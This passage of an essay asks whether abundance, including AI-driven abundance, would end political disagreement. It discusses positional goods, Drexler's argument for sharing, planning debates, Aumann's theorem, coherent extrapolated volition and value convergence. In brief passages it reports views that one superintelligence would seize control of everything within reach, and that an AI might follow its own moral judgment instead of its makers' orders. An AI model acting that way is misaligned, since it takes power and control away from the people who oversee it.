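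This last objection is good, but it doesn't entirely defeat Kavka. An organized force can restrain a few zealots even if it couldn't restrain a whole population of them. The number of zealots would depend on Kavka's assumption that success spreads, which he supports with a model but no evidence. Brennan and Freiman treat the comparison as a near tie and break it in favour of anarchy because they hold that coercion is presumptively wrong.

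Their disagreement has less bearing on the end of politics than it seems to. Brennan and Freiman imagine an anarchist camping trip where some rules come from tradition, others come from discussion, and honest disputes go to arbitration. Their campers have no state, but they have politics in the broad sense whenever they disagree about a rule that all must follow.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took a middle position. He imagined his own "society of angels", which Lukina, in *Angels, Demons, Us*, compares with the writings of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Raz's angels disagree about values and policies, so they need lawmakers. They need courts to interpret the laws and to choose where the law leaves several solutions open. They also need rules for repairing damage, because an angel who has misread the facts can injure someone by accident. But they obey without threats, so their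 law requires no coercion. Woodbury-Smith (2020) attributes a related view to H. L. A. Hart, who held that law and coercion are connected only because of natural facts such as scarce resources.

Aquinas's angels come closer to Berlin's condition. They cannot sin, and they all love God above themselves. They still have ranks, because a higher angel grasps through the single idea "animal" what a lower one needs several ideas, such as "bird" and "reptile", to grasp. Higher angels therefore guide lower ones, and Lukina counts this guidance as law. Authority survives without any dispute over ends, much as it would in Comte's society of scientists and willing followers. Coordination need not involve a dispute either. Drivers who are content with either side of the road still need someone to pick one.

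Rawls thought the state would still have work to do even if people shared a sense of justice. People are willing to do their part if others do theirs, but in a large population they cannot check whether others are doing so, so they need an enforced rule to assure them. Brennan and Freiman answer with a contract in which an organizer goes ahead with a project only if enough people pledge money. If too few people pledge, the organizer pays those who did. If contracts or better monitoring can provide the assurance, the problem is technical in Berlin's sense.

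Berlin's concession is therefore partly right. People who agreed on ends, on how to weigh them and on what they required in each case would need only administration. But Kavka and Raz show that people who share every principle they can name can still disagree about how to apply them. Better knowledge might settle many of those disputes, but not the ones in which angels rank their values differently.

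### Lukes's four conditions

The political theorist Steven Lukes applied similar reasoning to Marx in *Marxism and Morality* (1985). Marx expected communism to make principles of justice and rights unnecessary, since he thought these principles regulated conflicts that class society had produced. Lukes traced the need for them to scarce goods, limited altruism, conflicting ideals and imperfect knowledge, four conditions much like the circumstances of justice in Hume and Rawls. All four would have to vanish before a society could do without such principles. Marxists had spoken mostly about scarcity and selfishness, and paid little attention to conflicting ideals and imperfect knowledge.

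Either of the neglected conditions can cause trouble even among generous people with plenty of everything. Two aunts who care only about an orphaned child may fight over whether to raise him in a religion. A child whose benefactors disagree about what is good for him may need rights against them. Two relief workers with the same ideals may each send a full shipment to one village and leave the next village with nothing, because neither knows what the other has done.

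Ending politics requires slightly less than Lukes's list suggests. Scarcity alone does not create a political dispute among people who share an ideal and know the facts, as Rawls's saints might. Limited altruism alone has little effect if nobody has to go without. Rival interests arise when the two conditions occur together, so removing either would end that rivalry. But conflicting ideals can sustain politics even among unselfish, well-supplied and well-informed people who live under the same law. Engels's unlimited production would deal with scarcity, but he would need a separate argument to show that ideals will stop conflicting.

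### How little politics this requires

Plural ends guarantee much less than the politics we know, though sceptics sometimes write as if they guaranteed all of it. Raz's angels legislate without coercion, and some human societies have managed without some of the usual political institutions. Medieval Iceland had a national assembly and courts for more than three centuries but no king or police, and a person who won a lawsuit had to enforce the judgment himself. This arrangement did not prevent feuds, which grew severe before the Icelanders submitted to the Norwegian crown in the 1260s. In the Canadian territory of Nunavut, candidates for the legislature stand without parties, and the elected members choose the premier from among themselves.

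Permanent disagreement also need not be violent or even intense. European Christians once killed one another over what happens to the bread and wine at communion. Catholics and Protestants still disagree about it, but in most places they now do so peacefully, largely because the state no longer imposes one answer on both. In Schmitt's own history, too, each subject that Europeans had fought over later became much less contentious. He could reply that the fighting moved to other subjects, but plural ends do not by themselves imply that it must. Berlin claimed only that conflict would remain possible, and his claim would hold even in a society whose last common quarrel was about the date of a festival.

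The remaining disputes might not be so mild. Employers and workers can settle a pay claim at any figure between the offer and the demand, but citizens who disagree about whether a practice is murder have few compromises available. If abundance removed mainly the disputes over money, people might have fewer political disputes but find it harder to compromise on those that remained.

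## What stays scarce when production is abundant

However much machines produce, the total will be finite, and even ordinary economic growth would reach physical limits sooner than most people would guess. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, calculated that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, doubling about every thirty-five years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. On a high estimate, the Milky Way contains 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Matter from other galaxies would be out of reach, because even light travels only 8,200 light years in that time, a fraction of the Milky Way's width.

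Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, who found that an economy doubling every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. By Karnofsky's figures, an economy that doubled every year would reach the limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within 20. If AI speeds up growth as much as its promoters hope, people might reach the limit within a few generations.

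The economist Bryan Caplan objected to this kind of reasoning in a post for Econlib (2009). He wrote that economics "is about value, not matter". Not everyone can be emperor of a real universe, but he saw no reason why each person couldn't rule a simulated one. He thought nobody would care whether it was accurate at the microscopic level. In that case the economy could keep growing without using more atoms.

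Karnofsky replied to such objections in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, then imagined one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a full year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would overtake this total in a little over 9,000 years. He concluded that nobody has a good reason to expect a trend a few centuries old to last that long, though he did not claim to have proved that growth must stop. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) go further in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* They argue that, unless present physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways, both economic growth and value in a much broader sense have finite limits, though the second limit is far larger.

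All this rules out infinite wealth, but hardly anyone needs that. For Robbins, resources were scarce when people's ends outran their means, so whether a finite stock is scarce depends on what people want. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, or about a dozen for each person now alive. That is far more than anyone would need for a good house, good health and long evenings with friends, but someone who wanted to fill as many worlds as possible with happy people would run short with any number of stars.

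The homebody's preferences are satiable, because each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. The would-be founder of worlds has linear preferences, because she gains as much from the last star as from the first. Preferences for personal comfort are mostly satiable. Linear preferences belong more naturally to causes, such as a moral view on which two flourishing planets are twice as good as one, or a creed whose followers want it preached on every world. Linear preferences need not be selfish, so greater generosity would not remove them.

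### Positional goods

Some wants would go unmet at any level of output. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy from the positional economy. He defined the positional economy as covering goods, services, jobs and other social relationships that are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or become crowded with more extensive use (quoted in Donald Hirsch, *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*). Routledge, the book's publisher, gives a Rembrandt painting and an elite private education as examples of positional goods, and flushing toilets and high-quality food as examples of material ones. Fred Hirsch expected growth to make people compete harder for positional goods, causing more frustration and conflict.

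*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a blog post about the book, objects that this definition is far too broad and that Hirsch never shows why positional competition is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life to accept. The complaint about breadth seems right, at least where technology is concerned. Engineers who can build land cheaply can relieve a crowded beach by making another. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt would satisfy somebody who loves the picture, though not somebody who wants the canvas that Rembrandt touched. But technology cannot give two people sole possession of first place. The narrower definition counts a good as positional only if its value depends on others having less of it, which excludes the beach but still covers first place.

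Abundance can even eliminate a positional good by removing the reward people compete for. The college degree was one of Hirsch's main examples of a positional good. As degrees became common, employers began asking for them in jobs that had once required only a high school diploma, so students had to study longer just to compete for the same jobs. If machines did all the work, there would be no jobs to compete for, and people would value a degree only for what they had enjoyed learning.

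Keynes allowed that relative needs might be insatiable. Since the 1990s, researchers have used hypothetical choices to try to measure how much people care about these needs. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In the first, they would have twice as much of a good as other people. In the second, they would have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. Harvard Magazine reports that when the good was income, 48% preferred the first world, even though they would have half as much income there.

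A larger survey found less concern with rank. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents chose between a monthly net income of 3,000 euros while others got 2,000 and one of 4,000 euros while others got 6,000, with the same prices in both cases, or said they had no preference. About a third (32.8%) chose the smaller income with the higher rank. Fewer chose rank for leisure (25.3%) or low debt (16.4%). Their own child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than the larger absolute amount.

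Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, asked what people want from a high rank. They ran five experiments, some about school grades or car safety, with 4,934 Americans in all. In the income experiments, subjects chose between situations that differed in the subject's own income, the average income in the country and what other people believed the subject's income to be. On average, they would give up 0.164% of their own income to make the average income 1% lower, and 0.259% to have others think them 1% richer. For someone with an income of $50,000 a year, that is about $82 and $130 respectively. When the researchers fitted a simple model to these figures, being richer than others mattered at most 19.3% as much as seeming richer.

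Because people dislike admitting to vanity, the researchers obtained these averages by asking subjects to predict what most others would choose and paying them for correct predictions. When asked directly, subjects on average preferred others to think them poorer. The predictions reveal people's own wishes only if people assume that others are like themselves, and some subjects may just have a low opinion of their neighbours. Individuals also differed a good deal, and some would have paid to make their peers richer.

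*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* criticizes this whole approach, arguing that the answers depend on how researchers build the survey and that people's actual choices show that they care about real income. The gap between 48% and 32.8% somewhat supports the first point, since the two surveys differed in their samples and in the answers they allowed. Still, at least some respondents probably meant their answers. Behringer and his co-authors found that respondents who compare themselves with others a lot were more likely to choose rank on every item except debt.

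They also found weak evidence that present surveys understate how much people care about rank. People who were satisfied with their income seemed somewhat more likely to choose the higher rank, although the link was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for several other attitudes. This is probably because people who are short of money take the larger sum. If so, more people might care about being ahead in a society that met everyone's absolute needs.

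Competition for rank becomes political only where a rule that binds everyone decides who wins. Chess players have maintained a strict hierarchy for generations without a legislature's approval. Competition for the best stretch of coast is political because somebody must decide who may build there and whether the public may walk across it, and even people who don't want a house there care about public access.

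### Why a larger total favours sharing

Drexler (2018), in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argued that a vast increase in resources would make fighting over them not worth the risk. The title refers to Pareto improvements, economists' term for changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. Suppose two parties each hold half of a stock of resources. If the stock is fixed, one party can gain only what the other loses. If it grows by 50% and one party grabs 90% of the new total, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had before. But if it grows a thousandfold and one party grabs 90%, the other still ends up with 200 times what it had at the start. Drexler imagined that in such a world billionaires would build starships and the poor would have orbital spacecraft.

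His argument assumes that utility, the value a party places on an outcome, rises with the logarithm of its resources. Each doubling of resources then adds the same utility, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Someone who has just become a thousand times richer has gained about ten doublings. Taking everything instead of half would add only one more, and trying to take it would put the first ten at risk.

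Suppose two parties hold 1 unit each, and technology raises the total to 2,000,000. They can split it equally, or they can fight, which leaves the winner with 2,000,000 and the loser with 1. If utility is the natural logarithm of what a party holds, an equal share is worth 13.8, victory 14.5, and defeat 0. A party whose chance of winning is *p* can expect 14.5*p* from fighting, which exceeds 13.8 only if *p* is above 95%. If utility is linear, the same party expects about 2,000,000*p* and should fight whenever its chance is better than even.

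| New total | Equal share | Fighting pays above (logarithmic) | Fighting pays above (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 91% | just under 50% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 95% | just under 50% |

The first row assumes that the winner gets all 4 units and the loser's 1 unit is extra. If the loser's unit comes out of the 4 instead, the winner gets only 3, and the thresholds become 63% for logarithmic utility and exactly 50% for linear utility. With the larger totals, the difference is too small to notice. Under either assumption, the linear threshold never rises above 50%, however rich the parties become.

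With logarithmic utility, the threshold rises ever more slowly as the total grows. Multiplying the total by a thousand, from 2,000 to 2,000,000, raises the threshold by only four percentage points, and the total would have to be about 10³⁰ for the threshold to reach 99%. A ceiling on utility raises the threshold much more. If a party values *x* units at 1 − 1/*x*, so that no amount is worth more than 1, then at a total of 2,000,000 it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 99.9999%.

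In a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler stressed that the parties must see the whole gain coming and decide about it once. In the example, twenty successive doublings turn 2 units into slightly over 2,000,000. Parties that looked no further than the next doubling would face the case in the table's first row twenty times, and each time a better than even chance of victory would be enough to justify a fight. Considering the whole gain at once is a lot to expect of politicians, who seldom plan two decades ahead even when they believe the forecast.

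War also destroys things, which raises every threshold, including the linear one. Drexler therefore thought that greedy parties would do worse on average than parties who aimed at a division the others could regard as fair. But a party might wrongly believe that it was almost certain to win, or it might be right if it alone had the most advanced machines.

Abundance gives people with satiable preferences a strong reason for peace, but gives people with linear preferences hardly any. The two groups could get along easily, because people who want only comfort can have it with a tiny share of total resources and leave the distant stars to anyone who cares about them. The harder disputes would be among those who want everything for different purposes, such as a church that wants to convert every planet and a conservation movement that wants to leave them all untouched. Even they might prefer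 a treaty to a war, but the outcome would depend on bargaining rather than abundance.

Positional preferences are another exception. A party that cares only about being ahead values an equal split the same at 2 units as at 2,000,000. Drexler conceded that concern for status can limit cooperation, but suggested that vast wealth would soften it, because those at the top could keep their lead while everyone else lived well. He found the desire for power over others more troubling, because satisfying it requires having someone else to rule.

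### Who would own the abundance

Drexler's billionaires stay at the top, and some writers think they would stay there permanently. In the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, a blogger who writes as L Rudolf L considered what happens once AI can do all paid work, including founding companies. He thought people could no longer rise by talent or effort. Everybody would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at about the same rate and their relative sizes would not change. He did not expect mass poverty, and compared the best outcome to a richer, more static and more unequal Norway, living on AI as Norway lives on oil. He worried more that ordinary people would lose their leverage over governments that no longer needed their labour.

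Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* with eight reasons for doubting that inequality would become permanent, though he warned that any discussion of the subject soon turns into science fiction. One reason was that AI might kill everyone. Another was that a benevolent superintelligence might equalize wealth itself. He was not optimistic about this, because its makers would have to tell it to follow its own moral judgment instead of their orders, which neither companies nor governments have an interest in doing.

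He found taxation more likely. Voters who now accept large fortunes for the sake of growth might feel differently about immortal, unemployed plutocrats. If a wealth tax made fortunes grow more slowly than the economy, they would shrink as a share of it, and people would eventually become equal. Settling space might also help, because there are about 3,000 billionaires and, on his figure, 400 billion stars, so most settlers would live far from anyone much richer than themselves. Plutocrats who wanted subjects for their private planets would have to compete by offering better conditions.

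Alexander also suspected that age would come to matter more than present wealth. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state) of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spends it all has only the next $50,000. After a thousand years of saving, anyone alive today would be far richer than a newborn.

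Finally, in a sufficiently rich world, or in virtual worlds that people design for themselves, money might buy only prestige goods such as land on Earth and relics from before the age of AI. Alexander did not think an unequal distribution of these would be especially harmful. But he expected them to become enormously expensive, because their supply is fixed while the population that might want them could grow to fill a galaxy.

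Together, his reasons make a frozen hierarchy look less inevitable than Rudolf feared. Several of them work only through politics, because someone has to pass the wealth tax and divide the property in space. Alexander noted that someone must also limit family size if the state pays an income to every child, since a person with artificial wombs and robot nannies could have a million children. People would still have plenty to disagree about in these decisions, even if none of them were poor.

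### Whether prices would survive

Both men assumed for most of their argument that property and trade would continue. Rudolf defended this assumption by arguing that abundance would still be finite, so something would have to allocate it. Where many agents trade with one another, he expected them to use prices, because prices carry information about what others want and what they would give up. He allowed one exception, a single AI that did all the economic planning.

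On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called quila replied that we should expect the exception. Quila thought the first superintelligent agent would soon control everything within reach, so it would have no real trading partners. If it needed to know what people wanted, it would have better ways to find out than observing what they buy. If several such agents appeared together, quila expected them to agree to merge their goals and act as one. Rudolf answered that if AI improves gradually, several powerful systems may coexist for a long time, and that human owners may keep their property throughout.

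Rudolf and quila disagreed about how many independent agents there would be, but very little about economics. Rudolf accepted that a single all-powerful planner could do without a market, and quila did not say that many rival agents could. Even quila's superintelligence would have to economize on matter and energy.

In the socialist calculation debate of the 1920s and 1930s, economists argued over whether a planner can replace the market. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began it in 1920 by asking how a socialist state would decide whether to build a new railway. Its planners might know how much people wanted faster travel, and its engineers could list the steel, land and labour required. But if the state owns all the steel and land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. The planners then can't tell whether the steel and land would do more good elsewhere.

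Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, answered in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for each material and tell factory managers to produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. The board would then raise a price if a shortage followed and lower it if stocks piled up. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967 after his death, Lange wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and he compared the market to a calculating device from before the electronic age.

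Friedrich Hayek thought that gathering the facts for the equations was harder than solving them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that these facts are scattered among millions of people. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. No statistical office collects such knowledge, and much of it would be out of date by the time one could. Prices let people act on it without anyone having to collect it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

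AI has led economists to reconsider whether economic decisions could be made centrally. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that can be moved and processed centrally, which weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde is more sceptical in *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He calls "digital socialism" as much of a chimera as the older kind, partly because people change their behaviour in response to the plan and have reasons to hide what they know.

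Hayek's objection to central planning is strongest when people run the factories. A manager who expects a higher quota next year will understate what his plant can produce, but an obedient machine would have no reason to. Consumers are harder to replace. They may exaggerate their needs if the planner supplies whatever they ask for, and they often don't know how much they would give up for something until they have to choose. A superintelligence might predict their choices better than they could themselves. Hayek's argument does not rule this out, though nobody has shown that it is possible.

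Even a planner with perfect information would need something like prices. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered this at the end of the 1930s, when a plywood trust asked him how to divide its work among different machines. His solution, now part of linear programming, assigns each scarce resource a number equal to the extra output the trust could produce with one more unit of it. Economists call these numbers shadow prices. A planner can use them to compare the costs of two projects, even though nobody pays them.

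Shadow prices depend on what the planner is trying to achieve. A kilogram of a rare metal has a different shadow price if the aim is to build medical scanners than if it is to build telescopes. In a market, buyers settle such questions by what they spend, so the aims of the rich count for more. Lange's board could follow consumers' spending or substitute its own priorities. Kantorovich could tell the plywood trust how to get the most from its machines only after someone had decided in what proportions it should make its products. For a whole society, someone would have to decide the proportions between hospitals and telescopes, or between the comfort of people now alive and the number of people yet to be born, and citizens with opposed aims would ask the planner for different proportions.

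## Whether knowledge and intelligence lead people to the same ends

Citizens would stop making opposed demands of a planner if learning and reflection led them to want the same things. Comte expected scientific proof to have this effect, and some writers on AI now expect it from superintelligence. This is reasonable where people disagree because someone has made a mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organization Forethought, grant in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that much apparent moral disagreement is of this kind. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they predict different consequences. But MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that correcting such mistakes would bring everyone to the same ends.

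### What the agreement theorems prove

Two mathematical results seem to favour convergence, the movement of different people towards the same ends as they learn and reflect. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people must assign the same probability to an event if two conditions hold. The first is that they share a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probability to everything if neither had any private information. The second is that their present probabilities for the event are common knowledge, so that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows his, and so on without end.

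To prove this, suppose two doctors share a prior but have seen different tests, and it is common knowledge between them that the first puts the patient's chance of recovery at 70% and the second at 40%. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, the first doctor would estimate 70%, whatever test result she had seen, so the chance of recovery across all those situations is 70%. The same reasoning about the second doctor gives 40%. But the doctors share a prior, so there can be only one figure for the whole set, which contradicts the supposition. In practice, the second doctor would infer from his colleague's 70% that she had seen an encouraging result, and would revise his own estimate.

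David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed in 1962 that people can come to agree without a common prior if they share enough evidence. If neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible, and both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule as they watch the same endless sequence of evidence, their forecasts of what comes next will grow arbitrarily close. For example, two people with different hunches about whether a coin is biased will come to make the same prediction about the next toss. But someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair will never learn otherwise. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement takes, so two people may disagree for a very long time.

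Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) stress in *Change My View?* that this result is fragile. What a piece of evidence means to someone depends on what else that person believes. Suppose two doctors agree that a falling temperature is a good sign in one disease and a bad sign in another, but disagree about which disease the patient has. A falling temperature will make one of them more hopeful and the other less. In Freeborn's earlier model, rational people's beliefs can diverge in this way even though they agree on how the evidence works and how reliable it is.

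Freeborn and colleagues give a real example from September 2018, when Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to a US Senate committee about her accusation that he had sexually assaulted her. Beforehand, 42% of Americans in one poll were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The polls can't show whether these people were reasoning well or just siding with their party.

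A superintelligent adviser could help with disagreements like these, for example by devising a test for the patient's disease. But both theorems concern probabilities, not what people want. Two legislators could agree exactly on how many patients would ask for help to die and how many would do so under pressure from relatives. They could still vote on opposite sides, because one cares more about sparing people pain and the other about protecting patients who might give in to pressure.

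Someone who believes in moral truth could reply that "assisted dying is wrong" is also a belief to which a rational person can give a probability. The theorems would still be hard to apply. Aumann's theorem would require the legislators to start with the same probabilities for moral claims, which is a large part of what they disagree about. Blackwell and Dubins's result covers only claims that observation could eventually settle, and it is hard to think of an observation that the two legislators would predict differently.

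### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for using convergence in practice is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, wrote it to answer what such an AI should try to do. He began by distinguishing what people ask for from what they want. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helper who knows this should give him box B.

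The AI would apply the same idea to everybody and to much harder questions, predicting what each person would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wished to be, and had spent longer growing up with others. It would also estimate how uncertain each prediction was and whether the person's wishes contradicted one another. It would then compare the results and act only on wishes that cohere, which for Yudkowsky means that many people would strongly share them and few would strongly object. He wanted objections to count for more than support, so that a minority could block an action more easily than a majority could start one.

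Where the wishes do not cohere, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. Yudkowsky later added that if the wishes conflicted everywhere, the designers had probably chosen a bad method of extrapolation and should reconsider it. He also allowed that these wiser versions of humanity might not want an AI to carry out their wishes at all, in which case it should shut down or give way to something they preferred.

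The proposal therefore doesn't require people to agree about everything, and it wouldn't end politics unless they did. If even the wisest versions of the two legislators disagreed about assisted dying, the AI would stay out of it, and legislators would go on voting. But the AI can't always stay out. Suppose nearly everyone would want it to prevent murder, but people would still disagree about whether abortion is murder. To prevent murder, the AI would have to decide whether abortion counts, and it would be taking a side either way.

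### Whether moral truth would help

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, reflective people who start with different moral views could converge on those truths. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that convergence is more likely if realism is true. But people would also have to discover the moral truth and care enough to act on it.

Superintelligence might well help with moral discovery. Bostrom has compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human. It could simulate how someone's views would develop over millions of years of thought, from many starting points. They are less sure that people would want to know the result. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their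 outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. A good argument also might not persuade someone who heard only a summary. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who accepts a moral truth must be motivated to act on it. Internalists hold that sincerely believing an act to be wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may protect themselves by not finding out what is wrong, as some people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, like someone who agrees that he ought to give but keeps his money. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the true morality, if there is one, would strike most people as weird or even alien, which would make people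 more likely to avoid learning it or to ignore it once they had.

This suspicion is only a guess. A realist could answer that people who fully understood a moral truth would no longer find it alien, and that reluctance to hear it is a fault that reflection would cure. MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that most people do not seem to want to do whatever turns out to be best. For example, someone who wants to help the poor may not want to switch causes if she learns that another is better.

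People who all held the same moral view would have no disputes about ends, even if that view were false. Politics could therefore end through conformity, indoctrination or the deliberate alteration of minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask a narrower question, whether people would converge on the right view, because they want to know how good the future will be.

### How reflection could push people apart

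If there is no independent moral truth, the right answer for each person may be whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason why different people would then reach the same answer. Even two classical utilitarians, who both think the best outcome is the one with the most happiness, would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices "free parameters".

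The outcome of reflection depends partly on how a person reflects. When a strong intuition conflicts with a simple theory, one person may give up the intuition and another the theory. People also differ in how far they are willing to move from their present views. To choose a method for everyone, we would need a standard that they all accept, and it is hard to see where that standard would come from without moral truth.

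Nearly everyone today values health and wealth, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this apparent agreement is compatible with very different ends, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once everybody has plenty, people will turn to the ends themselves. A person who wants as much pleasure as possible and a person who wants to achieve his ambitions will both welcome a cure for malaria. With enough technology, however, the first may choose a state of uniform bliss, in which the second would have no ambitions left to achieve. If this is right, some disagreements about ends would become apparent only once people were no longer poor.

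They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres will still be near each other, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws people towards the same ends as they reflect. If human nature or moral truth does, people who start out in different directions will still converge, and whether either does is the point in dispute.

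MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that democracy may have spread, and slavery may have been abolished, for reasons other than knowledge and intelligence leading people to the same ends. Liberal values might have spread because liberal countries happened to win the major wars, or because those values suit an industrial economy that depends on educated workers. Trade and the fear of war also reward conformity. The Mormon Church long defended polygamy, but in 1890 its president announced a revelation against it under heavy pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. These causes might not persist after AI had replaced human labour. Excluded groups also won many past improvements by protesting and striking, which farm animals cannot do.

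Free parameters are a bigger problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse's hopes than for the idea that politics could end. They think a future built on a slightly mistaken idea of happiness could lose most of its possible value. But two utilitarians who disagree about happiness have a political dispute only if they must decide something together, such as who gets which galaxy.

### The quilt

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject convergence as a basis for AI policy. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They think much AI safety work depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually arrive at a single correct set of beliefs,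 values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry.

The image of the quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a large quilt of many colours than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. For Leibo and colleagues, the patches are communities with their own customs and values, and the stitches include courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise. People can accept a ruling they dislike because they respect the procedure, fear the police or profit from the system as a whole, so the quilt can hold together without shared values, though the work of repairing it never ends.

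Leibo and colleagues also borrow Scott Alexander's distinction between "mistake theory", which treats disagreements as errors that better information or reasoning could correct, and "conflict theory", which treats them as real clashes of interest or value. They regard coherent extrapolated volition as mistake theory because it gives more authority to what people would want after ideal reflection than to what they want now. They worry that any attempt to put one such vision into practice would become coercive, since it would dismiss everyone whose values did not fit. In one of their examples, some cultures take fairness to mean equal shares while others divide things according to need, effort or rank, and each idea leads to a different economy.

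Yudkowsky's rule of acting only on widely shared wishes addresses part of this charge, but not the complaint that real people might object to what their wiser selves would have chosen. Their objections would count only if their wiser selves still shared them.

Leibo and colleagues' argument is weaker when they decline to assume convergence on any kind of question, including questions of fact. They argue that standards of evidence are local norms like any others. A sceptic about the end of politics doesn't need this claim, and it makes the sceptic's position harder to defend, because engineers from very different cultures agree about which bridges will stand. The comparison with geometry is also limited, because a mathematician can choose an axiom freely, but whether people's values converge is a question of fact, which Leibo and colleagues say we should study empirically.

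MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people will converge, but they still look for a right answer. They hope that at least a minority will find it, care about it, and trade with everyone else, since people who want only comfort would lose little by leaving the distant galaxies to those with larger plans. Partly because of such possibilities, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. He and Moorhouse warn that trade would achieve much less if one group could extort concessions by threatening to create things another abhors. Leibo and colleagues want institutions that let people live with their differences, whoever is right. Under either approach, people would still have to agree on rules for dealing with one another.

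### What surveys show about changing values

Nobody can test ideal reflection directly, because it would require people with complete information, no social pressure and far longer lives. Researchers can only observe what happens when ordinary people become richer, better educated or better informed. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about topics such as divorce, religion and raising children. The psychologist Thomas Talhelm discusses its results in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (2026). Across 40 questions about values, the spread of countries' averages, measured by standard deviation, rose by 28% from 1981 to 2022. On whether children should learn obedience, it rose by 42%. More countries joined the survey over time, but the spread also increased among those that took part in the same rounds.

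Much of the change came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant of things like divorce and homosexuality while many others changed less. Hong Kong is some evidence against the optimistic view that everyone will eventually follow the West. Its income per person grew about as fast as Canada's, but the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from about 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell slightly.

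Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes gives people the resources to express values they already had. He cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which found that men and women differed more in traits such as patience and altruism in richer countries (a correlation of 0.67). This fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea that people's ends diverge once their basic needs are met, though rich and poor countries differ in much besides wealth.

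Talhelm compared regions within China. Growing rice in paddies required farmers to share irrigation and labour, which he thinks made rice regions more collectivist than wheat regions. Between 1982 and 2020 the country became much richer, and rice provinces grew slightly faster than wheat provinces. Yet the correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three-generation households, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Only the later figure was statistically significant, and the increase could be due to chance because China has only about thirty provinces.

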